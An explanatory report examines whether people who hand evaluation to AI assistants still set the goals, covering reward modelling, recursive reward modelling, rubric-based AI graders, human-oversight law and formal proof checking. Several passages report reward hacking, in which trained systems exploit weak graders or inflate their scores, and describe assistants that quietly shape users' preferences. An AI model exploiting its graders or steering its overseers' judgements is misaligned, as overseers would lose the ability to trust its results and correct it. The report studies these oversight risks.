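# Whether people who delegate evaluation to AI assistants still set the goals and preferences

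## The proposal that AI does the checking and people state the preferences

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on judgements of the systems' output. Someone compares two answers and picks the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. This works as long as the person can tell which answer is better. That gets harder as AI systems take on longer and more technical work, so researchers have proposed giving people AI assistants to help them judge it. These methods are usually called scalable oversight or amplified oversight.

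In one version of the idea, AI goes well beyond helping and does all of the checking, while people only say what they want. Whether people would then still be setting the goals, or approving goals that came from somewhere else, depends a lot on what "checking" consists of, so this section describes the mechanism first.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most useful tasks, unlike games, don't come with a score, and the person who wants the task done usually cannot write down a formula for success. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the score from the person's reactions. The paper calls this approach reward modelling and describes it as separating *what* a system should achieve, which people supply, from *how* the system achieves it.

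In the most common form, a person sees a request and two responses to it, and picks one. A separate model, the reward model, gives each response a number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the choice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses it in this form, where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores:

P(person picks response 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The reward model scores responses to predict which one a person will pick. If two responses have equal scores, it predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either. If one leads by one point, the predicted chance that the person picks it is about 73%, and with a lead of three points it is about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people actually made. The reward model then scores the AI system's responses, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and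 reward) makes the system more likely to produce responses that score highly.

So even here, with no assistant involved, people judge only a sample and a model extrapolates to the rest. Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* estimates that people contributed roughly 50,000 comparisons to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which was trained on some 300,000 episodes.

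The approach assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, which is often true. Leike's essay gives the example of a machine-learning conference, where a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet reviewing committees still agree on acceptance 77% of the time. But judging a result can still be too hard. Leike and colleagues list outcomes that an unaided person cannot evaluate directly: machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, and a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects appear years later. Length alone can also make a result too hard to judge. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a codebase and every factual error in a long essay.

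When people miss such flaws, the damage is worse than noise in the data, because people pick the response that looks right, the reward model learns to favour responses that look right, and the AI system learns to produce them. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example from OpenAI in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. A reward model that had learned from people's comparisons of how web pages look preferred a page with a stronger layout, even though its buttons did not work. Another of their reward models, which had learned from the choices of ordinary chat users, prioritised concrete and confident answers over accurate ones. They conclude that human preferences are "not automatically human intent", and this applies even to people judging without AI help. Anyone who objects that assistants distort people's judgements should also consider how poor unassisted judgements can be.

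### Agent k−1 helps the user judge agent k

When outputs are too hard for people to judge, Leike and colleagues propose using reward modelling to train agents that help with the evaluation, a method they call recursive reward modelling. The user first trains an agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modelling on a task simple enough to judge alone. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, and the user's assisted judgements train A₂. At step *k*, agent A₍ₖ₋₁₎ helps the user evaluate agent Aₖ. It can help by finding background information, summarising large amounts of data, interpreting what goes on inside Aₖ, or solving sub-problems that the user has separated out. The assistant only has to help the user judge Aₖ's work, which ought to be a simpler and narrower task than doing it.

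Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it directly, the user would have to read thousands of novels from cover to cover. Instead, an assistant summarises the plot and character development, checks the spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these results is a *subtask judgement*. The user reads them and gives the *final verdict*, the overall rating that is used to train the agent. The user also trains the assistant by reward modelling. Leike and colleagues point out that most educated people could do the assistant's tasks, though few could write the novel.

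The jobs in that list depend on preference to different degrees. Spelling can be checked without regard to the reader's taste, but whether the prose flows is at least partly a matter of taste. A plot summary falls in between, since someone has to decide which events matter enough to include. The assistant's work therefore already involves some preferences. Leike and colleagues could reply that the user trained the prose assistant, so its taste should be the user's taste, taught at an earlier and easier stage. They compare the scheme to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, and the user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and instructs the chief executive. In this comparison, people's preferences enter at every level, but they may not reach the top intact, because Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one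 step to the next.

The subtasks also have to cover every aspect of the novel. If one goes unassessed, training can push it in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list of things to assess while another criticises it for omissions. This seems sensible as engineering, but a list of what counts in a novel (plot, grammar, character, prose, and perhaps humour or moral seriousness) is very close to a statement of preferences, and in this variant an AI system writes the first draft of it.

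What happens as *k* grows is the part of the 2018 paper that matters most here, and Leike and colleagues are candid about it. The user does a smaller and smaller share of the evaluation. The user's contribution moves to higher levels of abstraction, or becomes coarser. More and more details are left "to be filled in" by automated systems, once the user trusts those systems to do it competently. Leike and colleagues discuss five lines of research that could help to justify such trust: design choices, testing, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. A lot hangs on how well these work, since the user's trust decides how much they stop looking at. (Leike's later essay adds a safeguard: people should evaluate each assistance task separately before using the assistance on the harder one. It also concedes that the recursion will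 not scale indefinitely.)

Leike and colleagues set aside the "preference payload", their term for the questions of whose preferences the agent should follow, how to weigh different users against each other, and when the agent should disobey. They consider one agent and one user, and regard the method as neutral between ethical outlooks so long as someone supplies enough feedback. This is a reasonable way to keep a technical paper manageable, but it assumes that the user has preferences and that the procedure measures them without changing them.

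### From help with checking to all of the checking

Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. The following year, a team there tested a simple assistant, a model that writes critiques of summaries, with encouraging results. OpenAI ended the announcement by stating its long-run aim of building assistants that people could trust to "take on all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", so that people could concentrate on communicating their preferences.

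In plain reward modelling, the machine does the task, while people check the result and decide what they want. Under the 2022 aim, the machine also does the checking, and people only decide what they want and express it in some way. The plan therefore depends on people being able to hand over all of the checking and still decide everything they want. That claim, which this report examines, is far from obvious. One reason for doubt comes from the 2018 paper, which starts from the observation that users understand their own objectives only implicitly. If people partly find out what they want by looking hard at what they get, then someone who stops looking may have less to communicate.

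In the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan asked what human researchers would do once AI did the research on making AI safe. Leike expected AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, but he wanted people to stay in control even long after they could no longer understand everything the systems did. Some people would still have to understand the high-level picture. The main open question is how much of that picture they would need to understand to stay in control.

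### How developers produce training judgements now

Practice in 2025 and 2026 has moved partway towards the 2022 aim, by a somewhat different method. In recursive reward modelling an assistant informs a person, who gives the verdict, whereas with AI feedback a model gives the verdict itself by applying written principles or criteria. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes using such verdicts either as preference labels for training a reward model or directly as the reward.

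The written criteria often take the form of a rubric, a checklist for a particular request. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI judge assesses each criterion and the results are combined into a single number. For open-ended tasks this is "increasingly becoming the default recipe", according to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026). Rubrics are attractive for human control because people can read them, unlike reward models. But a readable rubric can still be a poor proxy for the real goal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with weak AI graders, the training reward kept rising while scores from a reference panel of graders levelled off, because the system had learned to exploit those weak graders.

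Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a long document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. People at the company wrote it, with feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Claude uses the text to produce training material for its successors, including example conversations, responses that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible responses. People used to supply this sort of judgement by comparing responses themselves. But Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes paid workers on outside platforms who still do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

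OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that dozens of employees have contributed text directly and that a broad, company-wide group approves the final changes. It also argues that people should keep writing the document, because greater intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, and an instruction only to "be helpful and safe" would leave all of those decisions to the model. Sodhi and colleagues describe training that uses both reward models, which learn from millions of human preference judgements, and AI judges, which apply rubrics and are only lightly calibrated against human choices.

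In another OpenAI project, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits they wanted a model to have, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and twelve domains, such as health and law. A language model then generated the training conversations from descriptions of a trait and a domain. Each conversation comes with its own criteria. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real, and the criteria call for a clear retraction and no invented citations. The people in this set-up stated a preference as general as "truthfulness", and getting from that word to the criteria for a particular answer took many smaller choices.

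People do check some of those smaller choices. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used models such as GPT-5 to help draft 596 prompts and their rubrics for a test suite that measures whether models follow the Model Spec. The suite is for evaluation and is separate from training. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt, and people labelled sample responses as compliant or not. When the rubric-based verdict and the human label disagreed, people reviewed the case again to decide whether the rubric, the AI grader or the label was wrong. This process is more careful than simply approving the rubrics, but it covers only 596 prompts.

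Google DeepMind mixes human and AI judgments more openly. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training reward that combines a model of human preference data with a "Critic", a prompted AI model that grades responses against rubrics. Policy experts provide some of the guidelines for the AI judges in Google DeepMind's automated safety testing, and Gemini generates others, which people review before use. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* still lists human-preference data among the training material.

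*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the fantasy novelist's case. Ye and Benton trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write 1,000-word stories, most of which were scored by an AI grader no stronger than the model itself. At intervals, an expert wrote detailed comments on new stories, and Ye and Benton used the comments to correct the grader. Training with the uncorrected grader achieved 8% of the improvement that constant expert scoring could produce. Training with the corrected grader achieved around 80%, using up to twenty times fewer expert judgements. This supports the proposal, since it suggests that a little judgement from the right source can steer a lot of training if it keeps coming. However, the expert was Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human. The result shows that a grader can learn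 a stable set of tastes from few judgements, but the experiment did not test what would happen to a person's tastes in the expert's role.

People still supply the principles and many of the comparisons, and they review what the AI graders do. But AI systems now help write the principles and criteria as well as apply them, and the 2022 statement's clear boundary between preferences and evaluation is hard to find in any of these arrangements.

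### Two ways the claim could fail

The person may no longer understand what they are judging. Suppose the user approves a novel after reading a plot summary and a report on the prose, and the summary omits that the ending contradicts the middle. The user may hate books that do this, and that preference may be firm and entirely their own, but it cannot affect their verdict because they do not know about the contradiction.

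Alternatively, the person may understand the novel well, but the preference may have come from the assistant. Suppose every statement in the summary is true, but the assistant happens to list pace and economy among the things to assess, leaves out humour, and praises short sentences. A user who began with no settled view comes away sincerely wanting a quick, spare book. Comparing the assistant's report with the manuscript would reveal no errors here, though it would expose the bad summary in the earlier case.

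## What it takes for a person still to be setting the preference

With both the bad summary and the slanted report, the user still reads a report, thinks about it and makes the final decision to approve a novel, so a log of approvals would show no problem. We need other observations to distinguish formal approval from substantive oversight, in which the person's understanding and values affect the verdict. Four conditions cover most of what could be missing: understanding, influence, correction and revision.

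### Four conditions

A user who understands an assistant's verdict can say which merits outweighed which others, and can predict the verdict on a new case. To check this, a researcher could ask the user to predict the assistant's verdict on a manuscript that nobody has assessed. Prediction is a harder test than explanation, because a user can explain a past verdict by repeating phrases from the assistant's report. The new manuscripts need to be ones likely to split opinion, since anyone can predict that a book full of spelling mistakes will fail.

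Influence requires that the verdict change when the user's values change, and that it not change with an arbitrary lean of the assistant. Researchers can test the first requirement by giving the same assistant and the same manuscripts to people who want different things from a novel, and seeing whether their verdicts differ accordingly. They can test the second by randomly assigning the assistant to favour one of two books and measuring the lean effect, which is how much more often people choose a book when the assistant favours it than when the assistant favours the other one. The second requirement covers only arbitrary leans, such as one set by an experimenter's coin flip, because an assistant that points out a real contradiction in the plot should change the verdict of a reader who hates contradictions. An arrangement can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a grader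 that applies one fixed checklist for everybody meets the second because it leaves no room for an arbitrary lean, but fails the first because it ignores the user's values.

Correction means that the user catches wrong subtask judgements. An experimenter can plant errors, for instance by having the summary describe a contradictory ending as consistent, and measure the catch rate, which is how often the final verdict is still right. Some of the reports have to be correct, because a user who distrusted everything would catch every error but get no help from the assistant. The method also needs someone who knows the right answer. A careful reader can establish that the ending contradicts the middle, but it is much harder to establish whether the prose flows. For judgements like that, the lean effect may be the only thing an experimenter can measure.

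Revision is the power to change the criteria, divide the task differently and overrule the result. An override button that nobody presses is weak evidence either way, since the user may be content with the results. A better test is to have the user make a change, such as adding humour to the list of qualities to assess, and see whether later verdicts and the system trained on them change too. The division of the task matters as much as the criteria, because users are unlikely to think about a quality that no assistant reports on.

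A person can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The user with the bad summary fails the correction condition, and therefore the understanding condition. The user with the slanted report might catch every factual error and predict every verdict, but still fail the influence condition. All four conditions are matters of degree, and where to set the thresholds is a separate problem.

### Tracking, tracing and effective oversight

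Philosophers worked out much of this for autonomous weapons. Many states and scholars agreed in the 2010s that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built one from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action when the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is also their own. An agoraphobe who sees a strong reason to help someone in the street but cannot go out fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but fails the second, because the reasons are someone else's.

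Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn responsiveness into a *tracking* condition, which requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and facts. They take the word from Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an assistant that has agreed with its user about the last hundred novels may be tracking sentence length, and this would show only in a case where sentence length and the user's taste favoured different verdicts. Past agreement therefore cannot establish influence, and someone has to vary the values or the lean and check whether the verdict changes.

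Tracking is also too weak a condition here, because the reasons can belong to any human along the chain, including designers, programmers and legislators. A story grader that followed its developer's taste and ignored the user could satisfy it. The influence condition therefore has to specify whose values are supposed to matter.

The *tracing* condition develops the requirement that the process be the person's own. At least one human who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This understanding can come before the action. A drunk driver who has lost control of the car is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink earlier. A pilot who defers to a collision-avoidance system in a split second may be responsible for having failed to check it before the flight. This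 helps the case for delegation, since a user who trained and tested the prose assistant last month may still be in control without rereading its work today.

But people can also lose control when nobody intends any misuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No individual both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. The same could easily happen with an AI grader if the developer knows where it fails but the rater who gives the verdicts does not.

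Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more practical list. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge to see what to do and when), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. A rater whose scores never reach the training run would have only a pseudo-option. Self-control can fail through boredom, for example in someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving cars in which nothing happens. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which uses the same list, suggests that designers can help by making the work motivating. This report's four conditions do not list self-control separately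 because a lapse of attention should show up as missed errors.

Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by how well oversight reduces risk, which leaves out where the rater's standards come from. A rater could have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and good intentions, yet have acquired all their standards from the assistant that morning. The paper comes closest to this problem when it discusses anchoring, where a judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant notices mostly the information that fits it. It treats this as damage to epistemic access. But a set of true facts can also change people's standards, and detecting that requires the test with an arbitrary lean.

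### What the law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which is a modest demand because a person can be aware of that tendency and still over-rely. Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a near-final version, found the list loosely organised and noted that it omits understanding the system's *input*.

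Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the timetable updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard, on quality management. As a result, there is little official guidance on how much understanding or power to intervene is enough. Article 14 also probably would not cover someone who rates stories to train a model, because it concerns high-risk systems in use.

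Data protection law gives organisations a reason to involve a person in automated decisions. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises it, organisations may make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract makes them necessary, the law permits them or the individual explicitly consents. Regulators then have to decide when a person's involvement counts as meaningful. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) offered a tool for deciding this. The news site PPC Land reported that the draft required more than a token gesture and that assessors had to have authority to override the algorithm. The final guidance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*,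 also requires assessors to consider all relevant factors and not only the algorithm's inputs. In the case of the slanted report, an assessor who considers only what the assistant assessed will never consider humour.

Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that UK law on automated decision-making has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision still counts as automated unless a human is genuinely involved. The law firm Keystone Law takes this to mean that someone can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change the outcome. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

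The four conditions have the following nearest relatives in philosophy and law:

| Condition | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Sterz and colleagues | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Tracing | Epistemic access | Article 14: know the system's limits, interpret its output |
| Influence | Tracking, plus ownership to exclude manipulation | Causal power | UK: able to influence the decision before it takes effect |
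| Correction | Tracking of facts | Epistemic access, self-control | Article 14: detect anomalies, stay aware of over-reliance |
| Revision | No direct equivalent | Causal power without pseudo-options | Article 14: override or stop the system |

The legal column is weakest on revision, because the power to override or stop a system does not include the power to change what it assesses. It is also weak on the second half of influence. Data protection law is meant to protect loan applicants, so a loan officer who took every standard from the software might well satisfy the regulators if they had the authority to reverse its decisions and sometimes did. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) also criticize current rules for assuming that people can already oversee AI and for providing no way to develop that ability.

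### Deferring to a trusted adviser

These requirements may seem too strict. Patients follow their doctors' advice and pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, yet nobody concludes that they have given up control of their lives. A user who trusts the assistant's verdict on a novel has also made a choice, and delegation would be pointless if users had to redo the assistant's work. Fischer and Ravizza's theory partly supports this objection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the theory with someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin and is still responsible for the outcome.

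I think the coin also shows where the objection runs out.

Someone who decides by tossing a coin is responsible for what happens, but the result carries no information about what they wanted. A user's final verdict is supposed to carry that information into training. A user who defers to an assistant may be fully responsible for the verdict, but the system learns the assistant's preferences, and the only preference the user has set is to trust that assistant.

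How people defer also matters. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that delegation to doctors and lawyers is partial, contestable and backed by professional accountability, whereas delegation to a language model may become total and hard to contest, with nobody liable for the result. They acknowledge that evidence of such delegation is uneven, since most studies measure intentions or self-reported use. The contrast between humans and machines also seems overdrawn, because many patients could not contest a diagnosis, and an assistant can lay out several options with reasons for each. The difference lies mostly in how the delegation is arranged, so the four conditions can apply to the decision to defer, including whether users know what they have handed over, would notice if the adviser got worse, and could take the task back.

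For spelling, occasional checks of that kind are probably enough. Taste is harder to check, because a user with no independent view of good prose cannot notice when the adviser's taste differs from their own. The objection also doesn't explain why the user trusts the assistant. The user has a reason to defer if the assistant was right in cases they could check, but if it was merely agreeable, the decision to defer is as doubtful as the verdict on the novel.

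### What a well-informed person would want

Someone who thinks that only informed preferences count would say that an assistant brings people's verdict closer to what they wanted all along when it tells them the handsome web page has broken buttons and they change their minds. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who study assistance for human raters at Google DeepMind, take a similar view in an online discussion of their work. They would go beyond quick preference judgements by having people deliberate, giving them incentives to reflect, and using AI assistance to counter their biases and work out the consequences of their stated values.

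The influence condition allows for this, since it counts only *arbitrary* leans against the assistant. The problem is assuming that there is one thing a person would want if well informed. Charlie, a commenter in the same discussion, points out that people's conclusions are sensitive to fairly arbitrary changes in what they read and how someone frames the arguments. For example, a reader might want one book after an accurate briefing that emphasises pace and economy, and a different book after an accurate briefing that emphasises humour. Both preferences would be informed, but whoever chose the briefing would have decided which one the reader formed. Charlie also asks what happens if people regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human. In that case, an assistant that encourages reflection would not be neutral either.

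An experiment could separate the cases by giving similar groups of people different briefings, all accurate and reasonably complete, and checking whether their verdicts converge. Where they converge, the verdicts probably reflect the information, and the objection succeeds. Where they don't, there is no single answer to what a well-informed person would want, so appealing to what such a person would want cannot show that the assistant merely helped. Divergence is more likely if people form preferences while judging, and there is some evidence that they do. A briefing's influence would also be hard for the person reading it to notice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that users who treat a model's output as neutral information may unknowingly adopt the model's values.

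Neither side says how much divergence is too much. A person could also end up wanting different books depending on which of two well-read friends they talked to, and few people would call that a loss of control.

### Predicting the committee instead of convening it

Charlie argues, more radically, that the people on a committee reviewing an AI system's proposal would not need to meet if the AI could accurately predict their feedback. The committee is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict what its members would say and treat that as feedback before an important decision. Charlie thinks this might even be safer, because control by real people in the physical world is more exposed to manipulation than control within the logic of the AI's decision-making.

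Bridgers and colleagues reply that "humans are definitionally the source of information about human values". They mean that an action that no human would endorse even under the best conditions is by definition not in line with human values. Confirming that a system is aligned with those values will therefore take some kind of human input. They do not mean that people are good at stating their values, and they accept that time pressure or poor incentives can lead people to misjudge them.

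The definition makes human endorsement the standard, but an accurate prediction of endorsement could meet that standard without anyone being consulted. The test is also very permissive, because it rules out only actions that *no* human would endorse, and somebody would endorse most contested actions. Bridgers and colleagues leave open whose endorsement counts when people disagree, and what the best conditions are.

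Bridgers and colleagues make a stronger argument when they ask how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. Someone has to compare them with what real people say. If the comparison goes well, they agree that further human input could be more limited, but they expect some to remain necessary because values change and systems drift. A capable system might also behave differently in deployment than in training. The problem illustrated by the wolves and huskies applies here too. A predictor that has matched a hundred real committees has matched them only on the kinds of proposal those committees saw, and the most important decisions may involve very different proposals.

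If people's conclusions depend on what they have read, as Charlie's point about reading lists implies, a committee's conclusions also do. To predict its answer, someone must first specify who briefs the members and with what material, but Charlie's formula for the committee includes only the time and the proposal. Whoever fills in the rest is choosing among possible answers, so prediction, which was meant to make asking unnecessary, still depends on someone's preference. Charlie would prefer to learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency and disagreement. That might solve the problem, but the discussion contains no method for doing it.

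Bridgers and colleagues sketch a procedure in which carefully selected and trained people deliberate about questions, and an AI turns their answers into a draft constitution with examples of how it would apply. The people criticise the draft, and the AI either revises it or challenges criticisms that seem inconsistent with what they said before. This gives people real power to revise the draft, but the AI also chooses the wording, the examples and which inconsistencies to raise, and the final endorsement may partly reflect those choices. Running the procedure twice with different drafting systems, and comparing the constitutions that people approve, would show how much the AI's choices affect the result.

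Even if a prediction perfectly matches the verdict a committee would have given, members who never met do not know what they would have decided, so they cannot explain or reconsider it. A good enough predictor might even predict that they would vote to meet. Not meeting is a serious loss if people also want to do the deciding, but no loss if the committee existed only to produce the right verdict.

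## What formal arguments show about verdicts built from AI judgements

### When people can write the goal down exactly

Delegated checking works best when people can state exactly what they want, as they sometimes can in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is too long for anyone to read through, but nobody has to, because people had already written the statement of the hypothesis into Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*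 (2026), experts in Lean and number theory have vetted that statement carefully. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement in the library, ran several separately written checkers on the proof, and certified the result within a day.

People understand the statement of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis far better than the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to a 265-page working guide, written with AI help two days after the release. In that guide, the central inequality still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians nevertheless control what counts as success, because they fixed the statement in advance and nothing in the proof's 17 million lines can change what the statement means.

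People's control over what an AI proves depends on the formal statement being right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how far to trust AI-written Lean code, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this quickly, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its version of the theorem means. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions, and considered the existence of the AI's proof by far the strongest evidence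 that the statement was correct, and so that people had asked the AI for the right thing.

Readers can also easily mistake "checked in Lean" for a verdict on a whole paper. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and Xena counts around 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Mathematicians also want to know *why* a theorem is true, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. The formal statement did not include that preference, so no checker enforced it. Nearly everything a reader wants from a novel is also missing from any formal statement, and the user has to combine judgements about parts of the novel into a verdict.

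### A person's weights on an assistant's scores

The simplest way to put such a verdict together is a weighted sum. Suppose a user gives plot a weight of 0.5, prose 0.3 and originality 0.2, and an assistant scores two novels out of ten on each. If the assistant is accurate, the scores are as follows:

| | Plot (0.5) | Prose (0.3) | Originality (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel X | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7.3 |
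| Novel Y | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7.1 |

The user narrowly prefers X. If the assistant overrates Y's plot by one point, Y's total rises to 7.6 and Y wins. If the assistant leaves originality out, X gets 5.7 from the other two qualities and Y gets 6.1, so Y wins again. The user applies the same weights correctly in every case.

The assistant can even reverse the verdict while ranking the books correctly on every quality. Suppose it avoids extreme scores and gives X a 7 for originality and Y a 6. X still ranks as more original, but its total is now 7.1, below Y's 7.3. A quality's influence on the total depends on both its weight and how widely its scores vary, and here the assistant decides the variation. A user who looked only at the weights would not notice that originality had lost most of its influence.

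These reversals happen because the novels' totals are close. If X led by two points, it would still win after any single one-point error. But training makes errors more serious, because a system that learns to write novels for high totals gains half a point whenever it gets the assistant to overrate a plot by one point.

In the model, the user has exact weights and each quality contributes separately, but a real reader may forgive flat prose in a book with a wonderful plot, or reject any book with a contradictory ending, whatever its other merits. Current training with rubrics matches the model's arithmetic fairly closely but its assumption about the user less well, because the weights in a rubric need not be anybody's settled preferences.

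### Exhaustive division and accumulating errors

Leike and colleagues require the division into subtasks to be exhaustive, and leaving out originality breaks that requirement. An omitted quality effectively has zero weight in the weighted sum, so the agent can give up any amount of it for a tiny gain in another quality. If X's originality fell from 8 to 0 and its prose improved by 0.1, the reported total would rise by 0.03, while the user's real valuation would fall by almost 1.6.

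A program can confirm that a proof has no missing steps, but even an agent that looks for omissions cannot establish that a list of the qualities that matter in a novel is complete. Users may not notice that a quality is missing from the list until they come across a book that lacks it. Current rubrics are complete only if their writers thought of everything that matters.

Leike and colleagues suggest how a good division could support a chain of agents. Their argument works like mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The user can judge the first agent's work on a simple task unaided, so training makes that agent behave as the user intends. The user can then rely on that agent's help to judge the next one, so training makes the next one behave as intended too. Repeating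 this step could let the user train agents for very difficult tasks.

Leike and colleagues make this argument conditional on reward modelling working and on there being a limit to how far errors accumulate, which they leave as an open question. A toy model shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose each level inherits the previous level's error multiplied by *r*, and adds a new error *e* of its own:

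errorₖ = r × errorₖ₋₁ + e

If *r* is 0.5, the total error never exceeds 2*e*, however long the chain. If *r* is 1, ten levels produce an error of 10*e*, and if *r* is 1.5, they produce more than 110*e*. Leike and colleagues hope that training could dampen mistakes by using ensembles of agents, or agents that look for errors, which would mean bringing *r* below 1. Ensembles help most when their members make different mistakes, but assistants that learned from the same data may make the same ones.

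Developers already use models to grade other models, but that alone does not meet the conditions for the induction. Someone would have to measure how errors pass from one level to the next. The argument also assumes that the user's intentions stay the same throughout the chain. If working with the third agent changes what the user wants, the fourth agent learns the new preference, and its good behaviour no longer shows that the user is getting what they originally wanted.

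### The person's judgement at the end of a formula

To suggest how much a chain of agents could achieve, Leike and colleagues compare it to formulas in logic. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes a behaviour *x*, and the user decides whether it is acceptable. This resembles the formula

∃x. φ(x)

which means "there is an *x* for which φ is true". The user's judgement is φ, simplified to a yes or a no. With one assistant, the formula becomes

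∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

where ∀y means "for every *y*". For the novelist, we can read this as asking whether there is a novel *x* that the user would still approve after hearing any criticism *y*. One agent proposes the novel, another responds with a criticism, and the user judges the novel in the light of it. Each further level of assistance adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every", and formulas with more alternations can express harder problems.

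This would give a person with limited time a lot of leverage. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding one can take an extremely long time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The user only checks the trip, at the end of the formula, and the agents do all the searching.

The analogy requires that φ have a definite answer for every *x* and *y*, and that the user can work it out quickly and correctly. Even rare mistakes matter because the agent searches for anything the user will approve. If the user would wrongly approve one bad novel in a million, a sufficiently powerful search could find it. The critic also has to be good, because "for every *y*" includes the most damaging criticism, which a weak critic might miss. Current practice doesn't meet these requirements, since raters disagree with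 each other and sometimes with themselves.

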